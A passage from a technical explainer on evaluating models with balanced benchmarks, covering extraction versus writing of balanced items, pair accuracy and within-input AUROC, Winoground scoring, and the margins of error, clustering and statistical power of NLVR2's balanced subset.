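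### When a model can recognise the new items

Writing new items carries a risk that extracting existing ones avoids. If a model can distinguish the new items from the originals, it can still use the original bias to guess answers, even though the labels for each repeated input are perfectly balanced.

In Balanced COPA, for example, some new premises negate the old ones. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reprints a pair in which a woman tolerated her friend's difficult behaviour in the original premise and "did not tolerate" it "anymore" in the new one. If such wording were common in the new premises, a model could choose the alternative that looked more likely without the premise, and switch to the other whenever the premise contained "not" and "anymore".

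Suppose that a single-input model can guess a share *a* of the original labels from the repeated input, and that another model can tell original items from new ones with accuracy *d*. A model that combines the two abilities guesses the original label and reverses it if the item looks new. If its two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy on the balanced items is

*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) = 1/2 + 2(*a* − 1/2)(*d* − 1/2).

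With *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.75, this is 65%. If the model can always recognise new items, its accuracy is 80%. The model uses both inputs, so the 50% guarantee does not apply, but it never relates them in the way the benchmark is designed to test.

Niven and Kao had a similar problem when they included negated copies in the training data. BERT scored above chance on the test, which they attribute to patterns in how claims and statements occur together, so they trained it only on original items. Current models often take such tests without special training, so they have less chance to learn the difference between original and added items, but they may have already seen the published ones.

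One can estimate *d* by training a model to tell original items from new ones using only the input that changed, such as the scene or the premise, and then testing it on items it has not seen. If its accuracy is much better than 50%, the new items need rewriting. Making both halves of each pair in the same way is more reliable. In NaturalBench, for example, all the photographs come from existing collections and ChatGPT wrote all the questions.

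### Choosing between extraction and writing

Extracting a balanced subset takes almost no work if inputs repeat as often as they do in NLVR2, but it discards items. *NaturalBench* notes that balancing the answers in GQA, another benchmark of questions about images, removed over 90% of the items.

Writing new items can provide many more pairs and lets researchers decide exactly what differs between the two items in each pair. But it also changes what the benchmark contains. Zhang and colleagues point out that edited clip-art scenes can differ in very fine details, while two different photographs usually differ more. A benchmark with unusually coloured bananas no longer reflects the questions and pictures people would ordinarily produce.

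The choice of pairs can affect scores even more than the balance does. NaturalBench compares its method with one that paired photographs at random and had GPT-4 write the questions in the same way. LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model, got 86.0% of the randomly paired groups right but only 15.9% of the groups built from pairs that had confused CLIP and a similar model. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.5% to 38.3%. Both versions are meant to have the same balance of answers, so the drop mostly reflects how alike the photographs are. Many of the open models also use CLIP to process images, so they may have inherited the weaknesses used to select the pairs.

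For this reason, a low score on new items does not by itself show that a model exploited bias in the original benchmark. It helps to have people answer samples of both the original and new items, as Kavumba and colleagues did, and to report model scores for each separately.

The new labels need independent checks too, because the intended answer is often wrong. Once people have answered the new items, running the extraction procedure on the combined set keeps only the pairs whose labels differ. Doing this on the balanced clip-art test set would remove the 20.48% of items without a counterpart and restore the 50% guarantee for rules that use only the question.

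## Scoring each repeated input as a group

In a balanced subset, accuracy treats two items with the same input as if they were unrelated. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one often gives both items the same answer and the other tells them apart more often but sometimes gets both wrong. Scoring the items together can reveal this difference.

### Both right, one right or both wrong

Take a picture with one true sentence and one false sentence, and call these two items a *balanced pair*. A model can answer them in four ways:

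| Answer to the "true" item | Answer to the "false" item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | both right |
| true | true | one right |
| false | false | one right |
| false | true | both wrong |

A model gets exactly one item in a pair right if and only if it gives both items the same answer. The share of pairs with exactly one item right is therefore the share that the model answered identically. This share is 100% for a model that ignores the sentences.

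Accuracy is the share of pairs with both right plus half the share with one right. Very different models can reach the same total:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44% | 45% | 12% | 66% |
| Model B | 36% | 60% | 4% | 66% |

Model A's figures, which add up to 101% because of rounding, are what we would expect if it had a 66% chance of getting each item right and its errors were independent. Model B gives identical answers more often than that. It may ignore the sentence for 36% of the pictures and answer the other items with 75% accuracy, which would produce exactly these figures.

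The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for any model. If *B* is the share of pairs with both right and *W* the share with both wrong, the share of pictures for which the model ignores the sentence is

1 − (√*B* + √*W*)².

The estimate is 36% for Model B and zero for Model A. It assumes that the remaining items are equally difficult and that errors on them are independent. If some pictures are harder than others, the model will more often get both items right or both wrong, and the estimate will be too low.

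A model can also give identical answers because it tends to say "true" regardless of the picture. To check for this, evaluators can count the pairs answered "true" twice separately from those answered "false" twice. Let *h* be the share of "true" items that the model answers "true", and *f* the share of "false" items that it answers "true". If its two answers are independent, it will answer a share *hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) of the pairs identically.

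Suppose Model B answers "true" twice for 30% of the pairs and "false" twice for another 30%. With *h* at 0.66 and *f* at 0.34, the expected share of identical answers is 45%, well below the observed 60%. Some pictures seem to make the model more likely to answer "true", and others "false". But if it answers "true" twice for 55% of the pairs and "false" twice for only 5%, the expected share is 57%, so its general tendency to answer "true" explains nearly all of the identical answers.

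### Pair accuracy and consistency

*Pair accuracy* is the share of balanced pairs in which a model gets both items right. Model A scores 44% and Model B scores 36%. A model that flips a coin for each item has an expected pair accuracy of 25%, while a model that ignores the sentences and always gives the same answer to the same picture scores 0%. Both have an expected accuracy of 50% on individual items. A pair accuracy below 25% can therefore mean that the model's answers are consistent but depend on the wrong input.

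If accuracy *a* is at least one half, pair accuracy is between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. For an accuracy of 66%, the range is 32% to 66%.

Group scores are usually much lower than item accuracy, even for models that don't rely on one input. For example, o3 scored 86.1% on single items in NaturalBench and 55.1% on groups of four, but four independent answers with 86.1% accuracy would all be right 55.0% of the time. The 31-point gap by itself is therefore not evidence that o3 relied on one input, although o3 could still have given identical answers within groups if differences in difficulty offset their effect on the group score.

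#### Why Suhr and Artzi reported only accuracy

NLVR2 already had a group score called *consistency*, which Suhr and colleagues define as the share of sentences for which a model answers every item correctly. Because consistency groups items by sentence, it penalises a model that ignores the photographs. Pair accuracy on the balanced subset groups items by image pair instead, so it penalises a model that ignores the sentence.

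Consistency is easy to misread when accuracy is near chance. On the development set, always answering "true" gives 50.9% accuracy and 3.9% consistency. The consistency is above zero because the label checks left some sentences with only "true" items. MAC, a neural network designed for visual reasoning, had 50.8% accuracy and 11.0% consistency. Its higher consistency may show only that its answers varied, since coin flips would get at least 9.6% of the sentences entirely right, given that they have at most four items and an average of 3.46.

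Suhr and Artzi did not report consistency on the balanced and unbalanced subsets because selecting items changes it. A sentence with four items in the full benchmark may have only two in the balanced subset, and getting both right is easier than getting all four right. If a model answers each item correctly with probability 0.75, independently, its consistency is 32% on sentences with four items and 56% on sentences with two, even though the model is no better.

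Pair accuracy avoids this problem because every image pair in the balanced development subset has exactly two items. Anyone with a model's answers to those items can calculate pair accuracy without rerunning the model.

### Comparing scores within each input

If a model gives each item a score, such as the probability that the answer is "true", evaluators can also group the items when they calculate AUC, which is often called AUROC. Frequency rules did well on the drug-target data under the usual AUROC. To stop a rule from using how often the repeated input is positive, one can compare only items that share that input:

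1. Group the items by the repeated input.
2. Leave out inputs that occur with only one label.
3. For each remaining input, calculate the AUROC over its items alone.
4. Average the results over all the inputs.

A rule that uses only the repeated input gives the same score to every item that shares that input. Every comparison between a positive and a negative item is then a tie, which counts as half, so the rule's *within-input AUROC* is exactly 0.5. This is true even if an input has many more negative items than positive ones, so nobody has to discard items to balance the labels.

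Within-input AUROC can also reveal knowledge that pair accuracy misses. Suppose a model gives a picture's true sentence a score of 0.9 and its false sentence 0.7. If it answers "true" whenever the score is above 0.5, it gets only one of the two items right. But it scores the true sentence higher, so its within-input AUROC for this picture is 1. The model has related the sentences to the picture, but not strongly enough to give them different answers.

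### Predicting which drugs affect a gene

The difference between the two kinds of AUROC can be very large. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can predict how cells respond to a perturbation, a deliberate change such as adding a drug or switching off a gene. Each item in the main test pairs a drug with a gene, and the model must predict whether the drug changes the gene's activity in a line of skin cancer cells. The repeated input is the gene.

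The test set has 74,642 items with 265 drugs and 2,000 genes. The researchers used 10,000 results from 50 other drugs as evidence. Their simplest baseline is a frequency rule like those for drug-target data. It ignores the new drug and scores an item by how often the gene's activity changed in those results.

| Method | AUROC over all items | AUROC within genes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-frequency baseline | 0.990 | 0.500 |
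| STATE | 0.992 | 0.492 |
| PerturbDiff | 0.987 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard prompt | 0.742 | 0.465 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, standard prompt | 0.666 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, contrastive prompt | 0.935 | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, contrastive prompt | 0.980 | 0.556 |
| Contrastive voting, no language model | 0.989 | 0.574 |

STATE and PerturbDiff, which are specialised models of how cells respond to perturbations, scored almost perfectly over all items but were no better than chance at ranking drugs for a given gene. With a standard prompt for step-by-step biological reasoning, the language models did worse than the baseline over all items and stayed near chance within genes.

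Calculating accuracy separately for each gene would not have exposed the problem, because the baseline still averages 88.5% across genes with both labels. Most of these genes must have far more items of one label than the other, so predicting the more common label is usually right. Unlike AUROC, accuracy works as a group score only if the labels in each group are balanced.

#### Evidence from similar drugs

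Yuan and colleagues argue that the standard prompt encourages a model to find a plausible link between the drug and the gene and treat it as evidence of a measurable effect. Their alternative, CORE, looks up the effects of similar drugs on the same gene. It uses a network of biomedical facts to determine which drugs are similar, then divides them into those that changed the gene's activity and those that did not.

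For example, with the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly predicted that gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, would affect the gene GADD45B. Among similar drugs, the evidence against an effect outweighed the evidence for one by 3.35 to 0.38. Given this comparison, the model put the probability of an effect at 9.5%.

The voting version of CORE computes a score directly from such evidence, without a language model. Its AUROC within genes was 0.574 with 50 drugs as evidence and 0.627 with all 114 available drugs. In four other cell lines, where the perturbations were genetic changes instead of drugs, it averaged 0.703. On the main test with 50 drugs, its AUROC over all items was 0.989, slightly below the baseline's 0.990, so the usual score would not have shown the improvement within genes.

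The gains for language models are less clear, because much of the reported improvement comes from the models answering more items with the contrastive prompt. The researchers multiply each language model's scores by the share of items it answered, which explains why some scores fall well below 0.5. Dividing by that share gives Qwen3.5-9B an AUROC within genes of about 0.54 with the standard prompt and 0.57 with the contrastive one, and gives GPT-5.4 mini about 0.55 and 0.56.

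The contrastive prompt had a much clearer effect on how often some models answered "yes". With the standard prompt, 92.1% of the answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, were "yes", although only 29.0% of the test items are positive. With the contrastive prompt, the rate fell to 26.1%. A model can answer "yes" at a realistic rate without being able to tell drugs apart. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-4B answered "yes" 29.3% of the time, almost exactly the right rate, but its AUROC within genes was only about 0.53 after the same correction.

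Comparing items within genes could also let a method score an AUROC above 0.5 by ranking drugs by their general strength, without using any information about the particular gene. Some drugs disturb cells much more than others and change the activity of many genes. The voting method may partly rank drugs this way, because drugs similar to a strong drug are often strong themselves. Calculating AUROC within each drug as well would stop general strength from raising the score, for the same reason that drug-target datasets need balancing for both drugs and proteins.

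### Whether strict group scores understate ability

Some researchers think that requiring every answer in a group to be right hides what models can do. Much of this dispute concerns *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 400 groups, each with two images and two captions. The captions in a group contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model sees one image and one caption at a time and scores how well they match.

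Thrush and colleagues calculate three results for each group:

- The *text score* requires each image to score higher with its own caption than with the other one.
- The *image score* requires each caption to score higher with its own image than with the other one.
- The *group score* requires both.

Random scores pass the text test and the image test 25% of the time each. Passing both requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest of the four scores. The top two can be any of six equally likely pairs, so the chance level for passing both is one in six, or 16.7%.

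People had a group score of 85.5%, while every model tested in 2022 was below chance. A model can score below chance if it prefers one image regardless of the caption, because it then always fails the image test. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that a later model, SigLIP 2, was still below chance, with a group score of 10.75%. Its text score was 37.25%, well above the 25% expected from random scores, so it had some relevant knowledge.

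#### Matching the whole group

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a more lenient score. There are two ways to match two images with two captions, and their method chooses the one with the higher total. Consider a model that gives these scores, where each image belongs with the caption of the same number:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Image 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

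The model fails the strict test because caption 2 scores higher with image 1 than with its own image. But the correct matching totals 1.4 and the wrong one 1.1, so the model passes the lenient test. The model's general preference for image 1 doesn't affect which total is higher, because each total includes one score for image 1. A general preference for one caption cancels out in the same way.

With this method, GPT-4.1's Winoground score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, and the score of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, rose from 10.25% to 67%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the strict score systematically underestimates models. They also show that a model can raise its strict score to match its lenient one by training on the matchings it has chosen, without seeing the correct answers.

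Part of the increase comes from a higher chance level, since random scores pass the lenient test half the time. If we rescale both tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4.1 rises from 64 to 83, and SigLIP-B16 reaches only 34. SigLIP-B16's result is still evidence of knowledge that the strict score missed, but much less than its jump from 10% to 67% suggests.

The method also uses information that a model would not normally have, namely which items belong together and that each image has exactly one caption. This is like showing a model both items of a balanced pair and telling it that their labels differ. The information about groups matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. When Zhu and colleagues removed the groups and matched all the images with all the captions at once, SigLIP-B16 got 44.38% right on Winoground. This task is harder because there are many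 more captions to choose from, but a model that always found the right group and then guessed between its two captions would get about 50%. On ColorSwap, a similar benchmark where the captions swap colours, the result was 88% both with and without groups.

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground, but the comparison favours the model. The human score of 85.5% came from people who saw one image and one caption at a time and had to pass the strict test. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw the whole group.

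For a balanced pair in NLVR2, the equivalent of the lenient test checks whether the true sentence scores higher than the false one, as within-input AUROC does. This helps show whether a model has related the inputs at all. It is less useful for showing whether a repeated picture distorts the model's answers, because comparing the two scores cancels the preference we want to detect. Pair accuracy, with the model answering each item separately, measures this distortion better.

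### Consistency on easy questions

A group score can also fall because a model makes occasional errors unrelated to repeated inputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors with 544 questions that are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

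The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer consistently correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do, but not how often it fails at things it can do.

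Some drop is unavoidable, since a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general.

Unlike balanced pairs, these families are not designed to have opposite answers to the same input. An inconsistent result may therefore be a random error, while exactly one right answer in a balanced pair always means that the model gave the same answer twice. A model that samples its answers can still do this by chance, which evaluators can check by asking each item several times in separate conversations. If the model says "true" to both items on every try, it probably has a stable preference for that answer, either in general or for that picture. If the identical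 answers appear only on some tries, they are more likely to be random errors.

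## How many items the balanced subset needs

The balanced subset of NLVR2's development set has 2,300 of the 6,982 items. Suhr and Artzi call it "still large enough to evaluate", but that depends on how small a difference an evaluator wants to detect. They don't report standard errors, so the NLVR2 figures below are new calculations from their item counts.

### The margin of error of an accuracy

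Give each item a score of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the model is right with probability *p*, the variance of one score is *p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is the average of *n* such scores, so if the items are independent, its standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a model with 66% accuracy on 2,300 items, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points and the 95% margin is 1.9 points. These are the margins for other sizes:

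| Items | Margin at 66% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.6 | ±4.2 |
| 500 | ±4.2 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| 2,300 (balanced subset) | ±1.9 | ±1.2 |
| 3,562 (unbalanced subset) | ±1.6 | ±1.0 |
| 6,982 (full development set) | ±1.1 | ±0.7 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so keeping only a third of NLVR2 makes the margin about 1.7 times as wide. With only 200 balanced items, a benchmark can detect little besides very large effects.

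If a model always gives the same answers, its accuracy on these 2,300 items is known exactly. The margin expresses uncertainty about its accuracy on similar items that could have been collected instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the larger population "generalized accuracy". The usual formula suits generalized accuracy and gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A balanced-label test normally needs generalized accuracy, because a model's accuracy on two subsets can differ just by chance, depending on which items ended up in each.

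### Two items with the same picture

The formula assumes that a model's results on different items are independent. This is doubtful for two items that share a picture, so the pair outcomes from the previous section give a better standard error.

Let *B* be the share of balanced pairs with both items right and *O* the share with exactly one right. A pair's average score is 1, ½ or 0, so accuracy is *a* = *B* + *O*/2. The variance of the pair score is *B* + *O*/4 − *a*², which simplifies to *a*(1 − *a*) − *O*/4. With *m* independent pairs,

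SE = √((*a*(1 − *a*) − *O*/4) / *m*).

For the 1,150 balanced pairs in NLVR2's development set, this gives:

| Model | Accuracy | One right | SE from pairs | SE from usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, with independent errors | 66% | 45% | 0.99 points | 0.99 points |
| Model B, which often ignores the sentence | 66% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| A model that always ignores the sentence | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1.04 |
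| A model with both right or both wrong every time | 66% | 0% | 1.40 | 0.99 |

A model that leans towards "true" for a picture tends to get one of that picture's two items right and the other wrong, so its total score varies less than it would if the items were independent. If a model ignores the sentences and always gives the same answer for a given picture, the standard error is zero, because it would score exactly 50% on any set of balanced pairs.

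The *design effect* is the ratio of an estimate's actual variance to the variance it would have if the observations were independent. Clustering usually raises it above 1, but it can be below 1, as *Design effect in multicenter studies* points out for medical trials. For Model B it is 0.66.

In the unbalanced subset, ignoring the sentence instead increases the standard error. The two items for each picture have the same label, so a model that ignores the sentence gets both right or both wrong. If Model B ignores the sentence for 36% of the pictures, as estimated earlier, and gets about half of those right by chance, its standard error is 0.96 points, compared with 0.79 from the usual formula.

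### Items that share more than a picture

Items can also be related because they are hard for the same reason. A model may get a confusing sentence wrong for several image pairs, or get several sentences wrong because they share the same blurry photographs. These shared difficulties make the usual margin of error too narrow.

Allowing for clusters of related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

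Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much clustering increases the spread of scores by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes variants of school maths problems from templates. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

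A common approximation for the design effect is 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, where *c* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their scores. In GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, but nobody has published a value for NLVR2's balanced subset. If each cluster had four items and ρ were 0.1, the standard error for 2,300 items at 66% accuracy would rise from 0.99 to 1.13 percentage points.

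#### Choosing the cluster

In NLVR2, the safest choice is to cluster items by the original set of eight photographs. Items that share a sentence always belong to the same set, and items that share an image pair nearly always do. Clustering by only the sentence or only the image pair would miss items that share the other. Each item's identifier includes its set number.

There are far fewer sets than items. A set with no missing items has zero balanced image pairs if its two writers agreed on both choices, two if they agreed on one, and four if they agreed on neither. If every set were complete, the 1,150 balanced pairs would come from at most 575 sets. The label checks removed some items, which can leave a set with a single balanced pair, so the actual number of sets may be higher and is worth counting.

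Biological datasets rarely have such convenient clusters. Items can be related through a shared drug or a shared protein, and neither grouping contains the other. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistical practice, suggests listing every plausible grouping and using the one that gives the largest standard error, unless it has too few clusters to be reliable. It also recommends reporting the number of clusters and their sizes.

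#### Two ways to calculate the standard error

Let *s* be the score on an item (1 or 0) and *a* the overall accuracy. For each cluster, add up *s* − *a* over its items and square the total. The cluster-robust standard error is

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum of the squared totals).

With 66% accuracy, for example, a set with three of four items right has a total of 3 − 2.64 = 0.36 and contributes 0.13 to the sum. A set with all four wrong has a total of −2.64 and contributes 6.97. Sets whose items are all right or all wrong therefore widen the margin. If the clusters are balanced pairs, the formula gives the same results as the pair formula above.

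*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends this method to other measures, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive items the model finds. In its simulations, intervals that ignored clustering were too narrow, while the paper's own intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

The alternative is a *bootstrap*, which imitates the collection of new data by resampling the clusters:

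```
sets = all sets with at least one balanced item

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many sets as there are in "sets", with replacement
    take every balanced item from each drawn set
    record the accuracy on these items

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded values
```

If a set is drawn twice, its items count twice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters this way.

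We can get an interval for the difference between the balanced and unbalanced subsets by resampling from all the sets that have items in either subset and recording the difference each time. When the two writers agreed on one choice, a set contributes two image pairs to each subset, with the same two sentences, so easy sentences raise both scores. Resampling the two subsets separately would ignore this correlation.

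Neither method works well with few clusters. In Qiu's experiments, 95% intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On 40 tasks from two of the 12 code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. NLVR2 has hundreds of sets, but a balanced subset built from a dozen templates would have too few clusters for either method to work well.

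Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This worked well for scores based on one attempt per problem. It is riskier for a balanced subset, where ρ depends on the behavior the test is meant to detect, so an estimate from a model that reads every sentence would be wrong for a model that ignores many of them.

### The smallest difference the subsets can reveal

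Evaluators usually want to know whether a model does worse on the balanced subset than on the unbalanced one. If the subsets have *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent items and the model's true accuracies on them are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would put half of the observed differences below that threshold. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, called 80% *power*, that difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

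With 2,300 and 3,562 items and accuracies just under 70%, the standard error is about 1.25 points. The smallest difference that NLVR2's development set can reveal with 80% power is therefore about 3.5 points. If two subsets have the same number of items, each needs

*n* = 2.80² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

| Difference to find | Items in each, if balanced accuracy is 66% | Items in each, if balanced accuracy is 90% |
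|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,350 | 430 |
| 3 points | 3,800 | 1,350 |
| 2 points | 8,700 | 3,200 |
| 1 point | 35,000 | 13,500 |

These numbers treat the items as independent. Using the pair-based standard errors for Model B (0.80 and 0.96) barely changes the result for the difference, because the error falls on the balanced subset and rises on the unbalanced one. Similarities between items in the same set could still raise or lower the number of items needed.

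#### What a 3.5-point gap would mean

The label tendencies estimated earlier help show whether 3.5 points is good enough. Suppose a model ignores the sentence for some image pairs and gives the answer that each pair's label tendency favours. It would score 50% on these pairs in the balanced subset. In the unbalanced subset, it would score about 68% if the bias is concentrated in a few image pairs and 88% if it is spread evenly.

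So the gap for these image pairs is between 18 and 38 points. If the model does equally well on the remaining pairs in both subsets, an overall gap of 3.5 points means it ignores the sentence for 9% to 20% of the image pairs. A model that ignored the sentence for only 5% would have a gap of one or two points, which the test would usually miss. The test would miss even more cases if the model had learned the label tendencies imperfectly.

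#### Testing several models

Each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. If 20 models have no real gap, one is expected to show a significant difference at the 5% level. Chandrahas corrects for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. He applied it to nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Individual answers might have allowed a more sensitive test, but they were not public.

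For ten models, Holm's method initially requires significance at the 0.5% level. Detecting a gap in a single model at that level on NLVR2's development set would require a true difference of about 4.6 points instead of 3.5.

Comparing two models on the same balanced subset is more precise than comparing two subsets, because both models face the same difficult items. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of these differences. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and both models are about 66% accurate, 2,300 items can detect a difference as small as about 2.8 points. Treating the scores as unrelated would raise this minimum to 3.9 points.

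#### Showing that a gap is small

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, especially in a small subset. Hong and colleagues describe a *noninferiority test* for comparing two models. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable loss in advance, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. The same approach works for comparing two subsets.

For example, an evaluator might want to show that a model's accuracy is less than three points lower on the balanced subset than on the unbalanced one. If the true accuracy on both is 66%, each subset needs about 3,100 items for 80% power, with a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a true loss of exactly three points. NLVR2's existing subsets can rule out losses of about 3.2 points or more with the same reliability.

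### What to do when the subset is small

#### Use a suitable interval

The usual confidence interval becomes unreliable with few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 38 of 40 items right, the interval extends to an impossible 102%, and if it gets all 40 right, the interval has zero width.

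Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval when items are independent. Most statistics software can calculate the Wilson interval, which runs from 83.5% to 98.6% for 38 right answers out of 40. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, also works but tends to be wider than necessary.

As Chandrahas warns, the Wilson and exact intervals assume that items are independent, so they don't account for the link between items in a balanced pair. They do work for pair accuracy if each pair counts as one observation and the pairs are unrelated. For instance, if a model gets both items right in 12 of 30 pairs, the Wilson interval for pair accuracy is 25% to 58%.

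For ordinary accuracy, one can adapt a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues use for outcomes with several categories. Here the categories are both right, one right and both wrong. The method starts by treating every possible division among the three as equally likely, then uses the observed counts to work out which divisions are plausible:

```
from numpy import percentile
from numpy.random import dirichlet

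draws = dirichlet([both_right + 1, one_right + 1, both_wrong + 1], 100000)
accuracy = draws[:, 0] + draws[:, 1] / 2
low, high = percentile(accuracy, [2.5, 97.5])
```

If a model gets both items right in 12 of 30 pairs, one right in 16 and neither right in two, its accuracy is 66.7% and the interval is about 54% to 75%. A Wilson interval that treated the 60 items as independent would be 54% to 77%.

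Bowyer and colleagues also offer a Bayesian model for clustered questions, which gives each cluster its own accuracy. This suits reading passages that vary in difficulty, but the only dependence it can represent is a tendency for items in a cluster to be right or wrong together. It cannot represent a model like Model B, which is more likely to get one item in a pair wrong when it gets the other right.

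#### Ask each item more than once

Many models sample their answers, so part of the variance in a score comes from this sampling and not from the choice of items. Asking each item several times and averaging the results reduces that part. In an example from Miller where the items range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each item twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from which items are in the benchmark.

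The scores for each item's answers must be averaged before calculating the standard error, so four answers to each of 200 items give a sample size of 200, not 800. Miller also advises against reducing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. A lower temperature can change the accuracy and make the scores vary more from item to item.

#### Pool the parts of the benchmark

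Combining NLVR2's development and public test sets would give about 4,600 balanced items, if the test set divides the same way. The smallest detectable difference would fall from 3.5 points to about 2.5. Pooling is reasonable because Suhr and colleagues built both parts the same way and kept each set of photographs within one part. But researchers often use development items to choose prompts or settings, which can inflate scores on those items, so it is best to also report the two parts separately.

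The training set is much larger, with 12,599 image pairs that occur once with each label (25,198 balanced items) and 42,534 items whose image pair occurs twice with the same label. Together, these are enough to detect a difference of about one point. However, the training set is only suitable for testing models that did not train on NLVR2, which is hard to confirm when a model's training data is secret. Its labels are also less reliable because fewer people checked them.

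#### Draw the balanced subset repeatedly

If extracting the balanced subset involves random draws, averaging scores over many draws, as Ahmadian and colleagues do, removes the variation caused by which items are drawn. But every draw comes from the same items, so the average is less precise than one over the same number of independent samples.

Suppose that each of 200 pictures has nine "true" items and one "false" item. A single draw takes one of each per picture, or 400 items. If the items are independent and the model is 66% accurate on both labels, the margin of error is 4.6 points. Averaging over many draws uses all 1,800 "true" items but only the same 200 "false" items, so the margin falls only to 3.5 points. Even unlimited "true" items would not bring it below 3.3.

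Calculating the margin from the spread between draws makes it far too small. In this example, the scores from different draws would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dividing by the square root of 100 draws would suggest a margin of 0.3 points, less than a tenth of the real one. Bootstrapping the pictures and averaging over the draws within each bootstrap sample gives a realistic margin.

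#### Collect more items

If the subset is still too small, the only remaining option is to add items. To detect a three-point difference instead of a 3.5-point one, NLVR2's development set would need about 2,600 more items, an increase of 37%, if the new items divided between the subsets in the same proportions. Suhr and colleagues paid an average of $0.18 per item, so these would have cost about $470, plus the cost of the extra label checks. Writing balanced pairs directly would waste fewer items, but as discussed earlier, a model may be able to tell the new items from the old.

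New items help most when they come from new sources. In one of Qiu's examples, going from five to ten variants of each of the same 20 templates reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. For NLVR2, this favours collecting new sets of photographs over asking for third and fourth sentences about the old ones, although finding photographs takes more work.

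## Comparing the balanced, unbalanced and full scores

If a model answers some items from the photographs alone, its accuracy should be higher on the unbalanced subset than on the balanced one. Suhr and Artzi measured accuracy on both subsets for VisualBERT and LXMERT, two leading models of 2019.

### The published NLVR2 results

The makers of both models pretrained them on pictures with text before training them on NLVR2. According to *VisualBERT* (2019), that model receives the words of the sentence together with features from 144 regions of each photograph. Its 67.4% on the development set was a large improvement on the previous best of 54.1%. These are the scores on the full sets and on the subsets:

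| Set | Model | Full | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | VisualBERT | 67.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| | LXMERT | 74.9% | 74.0% | 76.4% |
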